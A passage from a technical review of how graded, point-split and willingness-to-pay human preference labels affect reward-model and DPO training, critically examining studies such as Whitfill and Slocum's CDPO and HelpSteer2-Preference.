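Deleting the 50s can discard real opinions, so it isn't a general solution. Suppose that for two explanations of tides, 60 annotators give the smoother one 60 points and 40 give it 50 because they find the two equally good. Deleting the 50s would raise the average from 56 to 60. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, propose redistributing the excess 50s. But that requires estimating how many are excessive, which is harder for response pairs because even odds are often the right answer. According to *What can we learn from the fifties?*, treating all 50s like any other answer biases aggregate statistics if some of them are uninformative.

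Asking people what they meant by 50 is simpler. *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. An annotation form could ask the same question after every 50, or offer "I can't judge" as a separate answer. The developer could then leave answers from people who didn't know or couldn't judge out of the loss, and send those pairs to someone with the right expertise.

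### Rounding

People also round their answers. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey that asks for the percentage chance of future events. Some respondents round more than others, so the same number can stand for a wider range of beliefs in one person than in another. Manski and Molinari propose inferring how a person rounds from all their answers, then treating each answer as an interval.

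For a reward model, the intervals would look like this:

| How the annotator rounds | Reward gap for an answer of 80 | Reward gap for an answer of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| To the nearest 1 | 1.36 to 1.42 | At least 5.29 |
| To the nearest 5 | 1.24 to 1.55 | At least 3.66 |
| To the nearest 10 | 1.10 to 1.73 | At least 2.94 |
| To 0, 50 or 100 | Never gives this answer | At least 1.10 |

If an annotator uses only three numbers, an answer of 100 may mean as little as 75. If the developer replaces every 100 with 99 and trains on the log-odds, this annotator will appear to have far stronger views than a colleague who writes 90. A loss that is zero whenever the reward gap falls within the range the annotator would round to that answer would avoid this. Like the ordered logit, it replaces exact numbers with bands, but the bands differ between annotators.

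Inferring how someone rounds should be easier in annotation than in surveys, because an annotator may answer thousands of questions. Rounding habits also seem to last. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, found that respondents' rounding patterns in the same survey were quite stable between 2002 and 2014. About half the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. This helps when using log-odds, which are most sensitive to small differences near the ends. People also favoured 25 and 75 over other numbers ending in 5, so some who answered 75 may have meant 70 or 80.

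A small budget forces everyone to round. The researchers in India accepted that ten beans limited people to multiples of 10% in order to make the task less demanding. For people who would round to the nearest 10 anyway, a budget of 100 points adds little precision.

### The pull towards equal shares

Rounding errors go in both directions, but other distortions consistently go in one. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed in five studies that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among the options listed in the question. They suggest that people start with equal probabilities for all the options and don't adjust them enough. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

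How a question divides the possibilities affects the answer. In an experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), people judged the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the week. Answers moved towards one half when the question was whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day, because there were two possibilities, and towards one seventh when the question was which day would be hottest.

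*Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes how Ding and Feldman repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans. Their results supported the original finding in most scenarios. Of eleven estimates, seven were in the original direction but smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

A simple model of the pull, which Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, support with experiments, mixes the person's belief with an equal split. With 30% of the weight on the equal split, someone who believes 80 reports

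$$0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 50 = 71.$$

The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.90. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, proposes a different model, in which people balance accuracy against a wish to stay noncommittal. A person who believes option $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ reports

$$\mu_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\lambda}}{\sum_j \pi_j^{\lambda}}.$$

When $\lambda$ is 1 the report is accurate, and when $\lambda$ is 0 every option gets an equal share. With two options, the formula multiplies the log-odds by $\lambda$. The models nearly agree close to 50 and diverge at the ends:

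| Belief | True log-odds | Report with 30% on an equal split | Log-odds | Report with $\lambda = 0.7$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.41 | 57 | 0.28 | 57 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 1.39 | 71 | 0.90 | 73 | 0.97 |
| 95 | 2.94 | 82 | 1.48 | 89 | 2.06 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 84 | 1.68 | 96 | 3.22 |

If Suleymanov's model is right and $\lambda$ is the same everywhere, dividing every reward by 0.7 removes the distortion. No single multiplier can undo the simple mixture, because it shrinks large gaps most. The mixture can be reversed directly, but the result is sensitive to small changes in high reports. Reports of 83 and 84 would stand for beliefs of 97.1 and 98.6, whose log-odds differ by 0.71. The simple mixture also can't produce a report above 85, and people do write 100, so the weight on 50 can't be 30% for everyone on every question.

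The best $\lambda$ also varies. Suleymanov fitted the model to an earlier experiment in which 308 Berkeley students estimated how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. When the question had two options, such as "exactly four heads" and "any other number", the best $\lambda$ was 0.70. With three options (fewer than five heads, five, and more than five), it was 0.05, so the students gave each about a third. With five options it was 2.17, so their answers were more lopsided than the true probabilities. Among 104 customers at a food court, the best single $\lambda$ for all the questions was 0.23, which would turn a belief of 80 into a report of only 58 on a question with two options.

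These results suggest using two-option splits, where the pull is at least always in the same direction. In longer lists, near-duplicates distort the reports further. For example, an annotator who believes response A has an 80% chance of being the best and B has a 20% chance reports 71 for A under the 30% mixture. If the developer now lists two versions of B, each with a 10% chance, the equal share falls from a half to a third and the annotator reports 66 for A, although their belief about A has not changed.

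Because the pull depends on knowledge, it can also shrink gaps on the prompts annotators know little about. Suppose their true belief is 95 on both a medical pair and a style pair, but they give an equal split half the weight for medicine and a tenth for style. They would report 72.5 and 90.5, and the learned gaps would be 0.97 for the medical pair and 2.25 for the style pair.

This evidence concerns beliefs, but a similar pull appears in allocations that express preferences. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found that how researchers grouped the options affected how people divided money among beneficiaries and what they chose to consume. The effect was weaker in people with stronger preferences. *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* (Reichelson, Zax and colleagues, 2018) later reported that one of the 2005 paper's experimental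 designs was unreliable, but did not dispute the general phenomenon. A developer who asks for intensity instead of probability should therefore still expect some pull towards 50, particularly where annotators have weak opinions.

### Soft labels from individual annotators

Collins and colleagues tested whether probabilities from individuals make better training data than choices. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories such as trucks and frogs. An earlier project had about 51 people choose a category for each image, and used the share who chose each category as a soft label. Collins and colleagues recruited 248 people and collected about six answers for each of 1,000 images, most of them hard to classify. Each person gave the most likely category and its probability, could add a second category with its own probability, and marked the categories they considered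 definitely wrong.

They then trained image classifiers on 7,000 images, changing only the labels of 900 of them. The table shows performance on 3,000 other images, judged against the choices from the earlier project. Cross-entropy measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's answers, and calibration error measures the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Lower is better for both.

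| Labels for the 900 images | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One standard category | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| Equal shares for all ten categories | 1.60 | 0.203 |
| Shares of about 51 choices | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| Average of about 6 probability answers | 1.37 | 0.203 |

Six probability answers per image were about as good as 51 choices. But equal shares, which contain no information about the image, improved calibration just as much. The better calibration may therefore have come from less extreme labels rather than from the annotators' knowledge, though that knowledge did improve the cross-entropy.

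Probabilities helped most when there were very few annotators. With one person's answer per image, the classifier's loss on images altered to fool it (an adversarial attack) was 12.6 with probabilities and 19.2 with choices.

All these figures describe the classifiers. Collins and colleagues didn't measure whether the labels to which each annotator gave 70% were right 70% of the time, and they warn that 50% may mean different things to different people. A well-calibrated classifier is not evidence that its annotators were well calibrated, especially since equal shares worked just as well.

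Probabilities also took much longer to collect. The median time for a probability was 32 seconds per image, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a choice, so six probability answers took 192 seconds and 51 choices took about 92. Reading time would probably narrow that difference for long responses.

The probabilities people gave may not have contributed much. Collins and colleagues simulated a simpler question that asks people to name only the two most likely categories, and gave each category half the weight. The classifier's cross-entropy was 1.30, compared with 1.29 when it used people's probabilities for those two categories and 1.28 when it also used the categories they had ruled out. These differences are well within the margins of error, although Collins and colleagues conclude that the probabilities help. Much of the benefit may have come from learning which second category was plausible.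 When annotators compare two responses, the developer already knows both options, so any benefit from a point split has to come from the number of points given to each.

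## A training experiment with willingness-to-pay labels

Whitfill and Slocum, who also proved an impossibility theorem, trained language models on numerical labels from people and compared them with models trained on binary labels. These experiments are the closest test so far of whether asking people how much better one response is than another improves a language model, though people answered with sums of money rather than shares of a budget.

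### The question and the labellers

The dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgments. For each prompt, a labeller ranked two responses and typed the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. The dataset also includes the labels that set values relative to a reference improvement. Whitfill and Slocum report that asking for a number added roughly 6 to 10% to the labelling time.

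The five labellers were a mix of undergraduates and freelancers who had labelled for language models before, and earned about \$15 an hour. Only one of them judged each training pair. On a small separate set, Whitfill and Slocum measured about 67% congruence between labellers. If that means picking the same response, and if positive and negative values together follow a bell curve, two labellers' values for the same pair would have a correlation of about 0.5. Roughly half the variation in one person's labels would then be noise or personal taste.

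CardinalPrefs is not constant-sum data. Although one figure caption in the paper mentions a fixed total budget, the task description sets no such limit, and the conclusion lists "WTP with a fixed budget" as future work. Labellers could therefore value every improvement at \$100, and the scale of the data depends on each labeller using dollars consistently across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's answers by their standard deviation, which corrects for someone who writes large numbers throughout, but not for someone whose numbers drift upwards during the day.

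### From dollars to a loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to changes in the log-probabilities of responses.

Write $\Delta$ for how far training has raised the better response relative to the worse one:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_c \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

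DPO minimises $-\ln\sigma(\tau\Delta)$, where $\tau$ is the weight on the KL term in the RLHF objective. Whitfill and Slocum call this weight $\beta$, but in Halpern and colleagues' version of the objective it is $1/\beta$. Whitfill and Slocum's cardinal version, CDPO, minimises

$$(\tau\Delta - w)^2,$$

where $w$ is the stated value after scaling. At the start of training, $\Delta$ is zero for every pair. The gradient with respect to the reward gap $\tau\Delta$ is then $-0.5$ on every pair under DPO, but $-2w$ under CDPO, so an improvement worth \$50 pulls on the model 50 times as hard as one worth \$1. When two improvements conflict, CDPO initially favours the more valuable one. The same property makes typing errors expensive, because a labeller who enters 500 instead of 50 multiplies that pair's influence by ten.

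CDPO differs from DPO in both its labels and the shape of its loss, so a better result could come from either. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes identity preference optimisation, which avoids some of DPO's overfitting. Like CDPO, it uses a squared error, but its target is the same for every pair, so it would be a useful control. Running CDPO with the dollar amounts shuffled among the pairs would be an even simpler control. If shuffled amounts worked as well as real ones, the benefit would not come from preference intensity.

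### Three prompts and two models

In the first experiment, which used real labels, Whitfill and Slocum mixed two models that differed on only three prompts. The only adjustable number was $\theta$, the first model's share of the mixture, with $1-\theta$ going to the second. Labellers chose the better response to each prompt, stated its value, and then said which model they preferred overall. A method counted as correct if it put more than half the weight on the preferred model.

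If each model always gives the same response to a given prompt, DPO favours the model whose responses are preferred on more prompts, and CDPO favours the one with the larger total of stated values. Suppose there are three prompts. On one, the first model gives a safe dose and the second gives a dangerous one, and the labeller values the difference at \$40. On the other two, the second model has smoother prose, which the labeller values at \$3 each time. DPO favours the second model, which is preferred on two of the three prompts, while CDPO favours the first, by \$40 to \$6.

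CDPO was correct in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%, a difference of 7.0 percentage points (standard error 1.4). The methods disagreed in 48 cases. In 12 of these, the labeller had no overall preference, so both methods counted as correct. In the other 36, CDPO alone was correct in 32 and DPO alone in 4, a split that is very unlikely to be chance if the cases are independent.

This is the best evidence in the paper, because it tests the trade-off between prompts directly against people's preferences over whole models. There are three reasons for caution:

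- The labellers had already written down dollar amounts when they compared the models, so some may simply have added them up.
- A small group of labellers produced all the cases, so 401 cases don't amount to evidence about 401 people.
- Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the set-up and expanded the one with promising results. If the final figures include the pilot data, they overstate the advantage.

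The experiment also doesn't show that developers need dollar amounts. With crude labels of 3 points for a large improvement and 1 point for a small one, the safe model in the example would still have scored higher, 3 to 2.

### Simulated labels with exact margins

In the second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a full language model on simulated labels. They took pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and scored them with a reward model that stood in for human preferences. CDPO used the exact difference between the two scores, while DPO used only the information about which score was higher. Both started from the same version of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The same reward model then scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

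Whitfill and Slocum set the starting model's score to zero, and on that scale CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's. The two methods ranked responses about equally well when the responses' scores were close, but CDPO did better when the scores were far apart. CDPO also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO would still outperform DPO with a tenth as much data, but these step counts only support the claim for a seventh as much.

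The larger problem with that conclusion is that human labels are much noisier than the simulated ones. CDPO received exact margins from the same function that later graded it, and no human labeller can report values that precisely. The test would be more realistic if the simulated labels had enough noise that two labellers agreed only 67% of the time.

The simulation was also as unfavourable to binary labels as possible, because the higher score always won, so a narrow win and an enormous one produced identical labels. If the researchers had drawn each winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, the lower score would sometimes have won in close pairs, and DPO could have learned something about margins by pooling similar pairs. The result shows that exact margins are valuable when the alternative contains no information about them. It does not show how much rough margins from people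 would help.

### Real labels and full training

The third experiment repeated the training with CardinalPrefs. Whitfill and Slocum measured how often each trained model favoured the labeller's preferred response on held-out pairs. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, rate how important each improvement was and classify it as mainly substance or style. Arena-Hard is a benchmark that compares a model's responses with GPT-4's.

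| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred response, substantive improvements | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, style improvements | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum interpret this as CDPO giving up unimportant style improvements to get the important ones right. The pattern is consistent with that interpretation, but on substantive improvements both models favoured the preferred response less than half the time, which is worse than chance. On tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, the two models scored within half a percentage point of each other.

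Weighting by stated value gives CDPO an advantage even if the values are not meaningful. For example, if labellers habitually wrote larger amounts for longer responses, CDPO would learn to concentrate on pairs with long responses, and weighting by the same labellers' held-out values would raise its score for doing so. The importance ratings are a fairer check because neither method trained on them. CDPO leads by 3.0 percentage points when the weights are importance ratings, compared with 3.9 when they are stated values.

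The paper gives no standard errors for these results, and its checklist describes benchmark scores as unsuited to significance testing. But win rates are proportions, and anyone who knows the number of pairs can test them. If the two models' successes were independent, a difference of 3.9 points would need about 1,260 equally weighted pairs to be statistically significant. Unequal weights raise that number. If one pair in ten is worth \$50 and the rest \$1, 100 weighted pairs are about as informative as 14 equally weighted ones. The style figures match 6 and 5 successes out of 9, although larger samples could also produce them.

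On Arena-Hard, CDPO won about 55% more comparisons than DPO, but both won very few. With the benchmark's standard 500 prompts, that would be about 30 wins for CDPO and 19 for DPO. If each prompt were an independent win or loss, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight.

The results also depend heavily on $\tau$, which sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Each cell gives DPO first and CDPO second:

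| $\tau$ | Preferred response | Weighted by stated value | Weighted by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0%, 65.0% | 47.2%, 75.6% | 47.7%, 65.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1%, 51.6% | 52.8%, 56.7% | 46.0%, 49.0% |
| 0.25 | 34.0%, 34.0% | 22.8%, 28.2% | 24.8%, 26.9% |

CDPO leads in eight of the nine comparisons and ties in the other. That consistency is encouraging, but the three measures overlap, so the comparisons aren't nine separate pieces of evidence. Whitfill and Slocum used 0.1 for their main results, so they didn't pick the setting that most favoured their method on these measures.

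The 15-point lead at $\tau = 0.01$ without any weighting is hard to explain by better priorities, because a model that concentrates on important pairs should gain on those and lose on others, as Whitfill and Slocum expected. Pairs with high stated values may instead have cleaner labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators were less consistent on pairs where they had answered "slightly better", and CDPO gives pairs with small stated values little influence. If this is the explanation, the dollar amounts would help by flagging unreliable labels, and a simple question about certainty might do the same. The squared-error loss could also be responsible, so the missing controls matter.

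Other researchers could run those controls with little compute, since each training run took about five hours on a single GPU. Whitfill and Slocum released the dataset but had not released their code at the time of the paper. There appears to be no published replication or reply as of December 2026. The August 2026 survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* still describes research on feedback richer than binary preferences as fragmented.

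### Prediction error and the scale of rewards

Whitfill and Slocum also compared how well models trained on each kind of label predicted stated values. The mean squared error was 55.9% smaller with cardinal labels. They argue that the two errors should have been similar if the dollar amounts were pure noise, or if Bradley–Terry already captured intensity from binary labels.

Squared error depends on units, however. Suppose three improvements have values of 4, 1 and 1, and a binary-trained model predicts 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The predictions are in the right proportions, but their mean squared error is 1.5. Doubling them would bring it to zero. Binary labels don't determine dollar units, so a fair comparison would first fit a single multiplier to the model's predictions, or use correlations. DPO has a related problem. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes a remedy called Cal-DPO,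 which adds a term to make the learned rewards comparable in scale to the true ones.

Even when the predictions and the stated values have the same standard deviation $s$, shrinking the predictions can lower the error. If the order of the responses is random, so that both average zero, and their correlation is $\rho$, the mean squared error is $2s^2(1-\rho)$. Shrinking the predictions by the best multiplier lowers it to $s^2(1-\rho^2)$. Training on squared error learns this shrinkage, while Bradley–Terry training does not optimize for it. Shrinkage alone cuts the error by 25% when the correlation is 0.5, and by at most 50% unless the correlation is negative. The reported 55.9% reduction would therefore require some additional information if the spreads matched, but shrinkage alone could produce it if the binary-trained rewards were more spread out than the values.

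The cardinal model would probably have a smaller error even if choices and dollar amounts measured the same thing, because a dollar amount usually carries more information than a single choice. With only one judgment per pair, the cardinal model had better data. To show that dollar amounts contain information that choices could never reveal, the researchers would need to collect many choices on each pair and check whether the gap in error persists.

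A very uneven distribution of stated values would also be consistent with Bradley–Terry. The model restricts the noise in repeated choices within one pair, but not how the gaps vary from one pair to another. A dataset with 900 gaps of 0.1 and 100 gaps of 5 is compatible with it, as long as the win rates are about 52% for the small gaps and 99% for the large ones.

### Stated values and real payments

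People often say they would pay more for something than they pay when the money is real. Economists call the difference *hypothetical bias*. Whitfill and Slocum justify asking a hypothetical question by citing a finding that stated and real payments are not very different.

The finding comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, in which Murphy, Allen and colleagues compared 83 pairs of stated and actual values from 28 studies. The median stated value was 1.35 times the actual one, which supports Whitfill and Slocum, but the mean ratio was 2.60. Ten of the comparisons had an average ratio of 10.3, and the researchers found no pattern that explained them.

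If a labeller exaggerates every value by the same factor, dividing by that labeller's standard deviation removes the exaggeration, so it does no harm when training a language model. Exaggeration that varies with the improvement is a concern, and Murphy and colleagues found that it grows with the amount. In their simplest model, a stated value of \$7.18 predicts a payment of \$3.89, and \$26.55 predicts \$10.24, so a 3.7-fold increase in stated value corresponds to only a 2.6-fold increase in payment. Rescaling can't correct that, so CDPO would give the most valuable improvements too much weight. Part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact, since goods whose value people happened to overstate will tend to be among those with high stated values.

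Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found a smaller bias, with people overstating what they would pay by 21% on average across 77 studies. The bias rose by only about 0.02% for each extra dollar of value, and the evidence for that increase was weak. The type of product mattered more. When researchers asked directly what people would pay, the predicted overstatement was 9% for everyday goods and 28% for specialty goods, which take more effort to find and compare. If labellers treated medical advice like a specialty good and prose style like an everyday one, they would overvalue the medical improvement by about 17% relative to the stylistic one, which is a small error if the true values differ by a factor of 20 or more.

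Both reviews cover goods that people could buy for themselves, such as a pint of strawberries. A labeller who values a safe dose for a stranger's child has no such purchase to imagine. One labeller might state what they would pay if they were the parent, while another might state what the answer is worth to them personally, which could be nothing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often construct a preference on the spot from contextual cues. In two other datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Since one person judged each training pair in CardinalPrefs, the training labels can't show how many dollar amounts were improvised.

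Economists usually discourage careless answers by making people pay. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction, a person bids on a response and a computer then draws a random price. If the bid is higher than the price, the person buys at that price, and otherwise they buy nothing. The best strategy is to bid what the response is worth to them. Someone who values a response at \$8 but bids \$12 will overpay if the price falls between the two. If they bid \$5, they will miss worthwhile purchases at prices between \$5 and \$8.

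*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) used this format for AI-generated text, with bids of up to \$15 to use a chosen passage, but it treats the bids as hypothetical or only weakly incentivised. The auction works only if bidders want the text. A developer could try it with users who have asked their own questions, but it would not suit hired labellers, who have no use for the answer to a question they didn't ask, such as an explanation of tides.

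Asking users about whole models would at least give them something familiar to value. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked with four models side by side and then stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. These amounts were also hypothetical, but they measure preferences between models. Whitfill and Slocum considered such preferences so hard to obtain that they built theirs from three prompts. If the same users also valued individual improvements, a developer could test whether those values predict which model people would pay more for.

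Schmidt and Bijmolt note that personal budgets don't constrain answers when nobody has to pay. Constant-sum credits would restore some scarcity without real money. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers had no such limit, so their results can't show whether one would have made the values more accurate or only made them sum to a fixed total.

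## Reward models trained on graded, slider and tied labels

Few developers ask annotators for points or dollar amounts, but many ask how strongly they prefer a response, with options such as "slightly better" and "much better". These grades are a coarse version of a point split. Several teams have trained models with and without them, and those experiments are the closest substitute for a direct test of constant-sum data.

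### The grades in existing datasets

According to Lambert, Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Because the number of points was even, annotators could not record a tie. Anthropic trained its reward model only on wins and losses. An eight-point answer can carry up to three bits of information and a win or loss at most one, so reducing the ratings to wins and losses could discard two thirds of the information annotators recorded.

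Llama 2's developers kept the grades and used them as margins. The lowest grade, which Amini and colleagues report as "negligibly better / unsure", covers both indifference and doubt, as a 50 to 50 split does.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) gave annotators seven options. They could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid. The study deliberately left out "equally good" to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences.

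Relative grades are still the most common format in 2026, according to Lambert, and some scales include a tie. The public leaderboard Arena also lets users declare a tie. The largest recent human preference datasets that developers have released alongside models are HelpSteer2-Preference and its 2025 successor, HelpSteer3-Preference. No developer has released an open model with all its human preference data and collection methods, so outsiders know little about the formats that leading companies use.

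Many teams avoid the cost of human data by having a language model judge the responses. For INF-ORM, a reward model from 2024, GPT-4o graded each pair, and the developers assigned margins of 1, 3 and 10 to "slightly better", "better" and "much better". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the same three numbers as weights in the loss, with 10 for a good response against a bad one. Wang and colleagues used 1, 2 and 3 for the same three grades. The annotators' answers give no basis for choosing between the two sets of numbers, whereas with point splits the annotators would at least supply the numbers themselves.

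None of these datasets uses constant-sum splits. The best-known collections use grades, though somebody may have published point splits between responses in a less prominent dataset. The annotation software Potato has a constant-sum form, but its examples divide points among topics in an article and emotions in a post, not between competing responses. Potato can also require a minimum number of points for every option, which would be useful for reward modelling. With a minimum of 5, the most lopsided split is 95 to 5, which limits the log-odds to 2.94 instead of letting them become infinite. However, a developer could no longer distinguish annotators who wanted to write 95 from those who wanted to write 100.

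### How several opinions became one grade

Three to five people judged most pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues coded the answers from −3 to 3, with no zero, kept the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded their average. They dropped the 10% of pairs where those three answers were more than two steps apart and the 22% where the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

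These steps raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of the increase comes automatically from discarding the answers that disagree most.

The filtering also affects what a reward model can learn. Without a zero on the scale, −1 and 1 are the only answers that favour different responses and lie within two steps of each other. Any three answers made up of −1s and 1s, with at least one of each, average −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero. So in every remaining pair, the answers that counted all favoured the same response. The filtering removed pairs on which two people slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other, although a soft label of two thirds would have given such a pair a sensible reward gap of 0.69.

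Plain Bradley–Terry training normally infers the size of reward gaps from disagreement between labels. In this dataset every win was unanimous, so it could infer gap sizes only by pooling information across similar pairs. The dataset therefore favours losses that use the grades.

Before comparing the two responses, the annotators had also rated each on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the preference grade, perhaps partly because annotators wanted their ratings and preferences to match. But when both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of pairs. Comparing the responses revealed differences too small for the rating scale, and splitting points between them should too.

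### Ranking accuracy on matched data

With ratings and grades for the same responses, Wang and colleagues could compare formats without changing the prompts. They started every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that check whether a model gives the better of two responses the higher reward. Some of the Bradley–Terry models first trained on the helpfulness ratings:

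| Training method | Accuracy without rating training first | Accuracy after rating training |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Grade as a margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Grade as a weight | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Human grades improved ranking accuracy when used as weights. Using them as margins without rating training did not change average accuracy, but it raised accuracy on safety from 90.5% to 94.6% and lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 94.8%.

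A lead of 1.2 points is small. Its standard error would be about 0.7 points if all tasks counted equally and the two models made independent errors. This excludes variation between training runs, and Wang and colleagues report only one score per method. The weighted loss leads in both columns, which is weak evidence that the advantage is real.

Ratings alone did about as well as the best use of the grades, and the two together did better than either. A constant-sum point split, like a grade, doesn't measure how good the responses are overall. A developer who switched from ratings to point splits could therefore lose information that helped here, so collecting both would be safer.

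RewardBench checks only the order of the rewards, so these results don't show whether the gaps between them became more accurate. Wang and colleagues call the rating-trained model well calibrated, by which they mean that its scores usually stay between 0 and 4, where each number has a meaning, while their best Bradley–Terry model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7. These ranges don't show whether 80% of people prefer a response when the model predicts that 80% will.

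That best model reached 94.1% after a further step that extrapolated from the rating-trained model. On 1 October 2024 it led more than 140 reward models, with a Skywork model second at 93.8%. It no longer leads. HelpSteer3-Preference followed in 2025, and by September 2026 Khorasani and colleagues were using a second-generation Skywork model as their judge. The comparison of losses is still useful because it held the data and the starting model fixed.

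### Grades and the trained language model

Better rankings don't always lead a model to write better responses. Wang and colleagues also trained language models directly on the grades, using three versions of DPO. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses, plain DPO scored 40.4%, the margin version 41.1% and the weighted version 41.0%, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, all three scored between 52.6% and 52.9%.

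The training algorithm mattered far more. With the same reward model, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO reached 58.6% on Arena-Hard, while the simpler REINFORCE reached 85.0%.

Other direct comparisons of DPO with margins against plain DPO also found small effects when people supplied the strengths:

| Data | Language model | Judge | Win rate with margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Llama 3.2, 1B | Skywork reward model | 50.6% |
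| HelpSteer3-Preference | Llama 3.1, 8B | Skywork reward model | 54.8% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6B | GPT-4 | 53.6% |

The HelpSteer3 figures come from Khorasani and colleagues, who used 800 prompts. The 95% confidence intervals are 47.2% to 53.9% for the small model and 51.4% to 58.2% for the larger one, and they don't cover variation between training runs. The figure for summaries is the average of five results that Amini and colleagues report for different levels of randomness in the model's output. Those results range from 48% to 62% on 100 prompts.

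Khorasani and colleagues got much better results when, in addition to using margins, they divided each response's score by its length and learned how noisy the judgments are for each kind of prompt. With the larger model, this full method beat plain DPO on 65.3% of the 800 prompts, compared with 56.6% without the learned noise scale. SimPO, an existing method that also corrects for length but ignores preference strength, reached 58.9%. The grades therefore probably explain little of the gain, though running the full method with the margins set to zero would test this most directly.

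Amini and colleagues found larger effects when a classifier supplied the preference strengths. In one experiment, they trained a model to write less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO with an offset cut toxicity almost in half, while plain DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the gap between the two methods was smaller. The classifier's scores both set the offsets and measured the resulting toxicity, which gave the method the same advantage as the exact margins in Whitfill and Slocum's simulation.

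The formula for the offset may explain why the human scores helped less. Amini and colleagues set the offset to $\ln x$, where $x$ is the difference between the two responses' scores. At the start of training, when the model's own gap is zero, the size of the gradient is

$$\sigma(\ln x) = \frac{x}{1+x}.$$

A classifier can give two responses nearly equal scores. A score difference of 0.1 produces a gradient of 0.09, compared with 0.67 for a difference of 2, so close pairs have little influence. In effect, the offset acts as a weight, and weighting also worked better than a margin on HelpSteer2-Preference. People scored the summaries in whole points from 1 to 7, so the winner's score was between 1 and 6 points higher than the loser's. A difference of 1 gives a gradient of 0.50, the same as in plain DPO, and a difference of 6 gives 0.86, so the strongest human preference counted less than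 twice as much as the weakest.

### A slider between two robot paths

If grades help little because they are coarse, a finer scale might help more. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) tested a slider on robots. A person watches two possible paths and moves the slider towards the better one. The slider's position $s$ runs from −1 to 1 and is equivalent to a split of 100 points. A position of 0.4 corresponds to a split of 70 to 30, and each step of 0.1 shifts five points from one path to the other.

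Their model of the answer is

$$s = \frac{d}{c}, \quad \text{limited to the range } -1 \text{ to } 1,$$

where $d$ is the reward gap and $c$ is the gap at which the person pushes the slider all the way. This is the interval reading, with the ends of the slider treated as lower bounds. The learner estimates $c$ along with the rewards and allows for random error in the answers.

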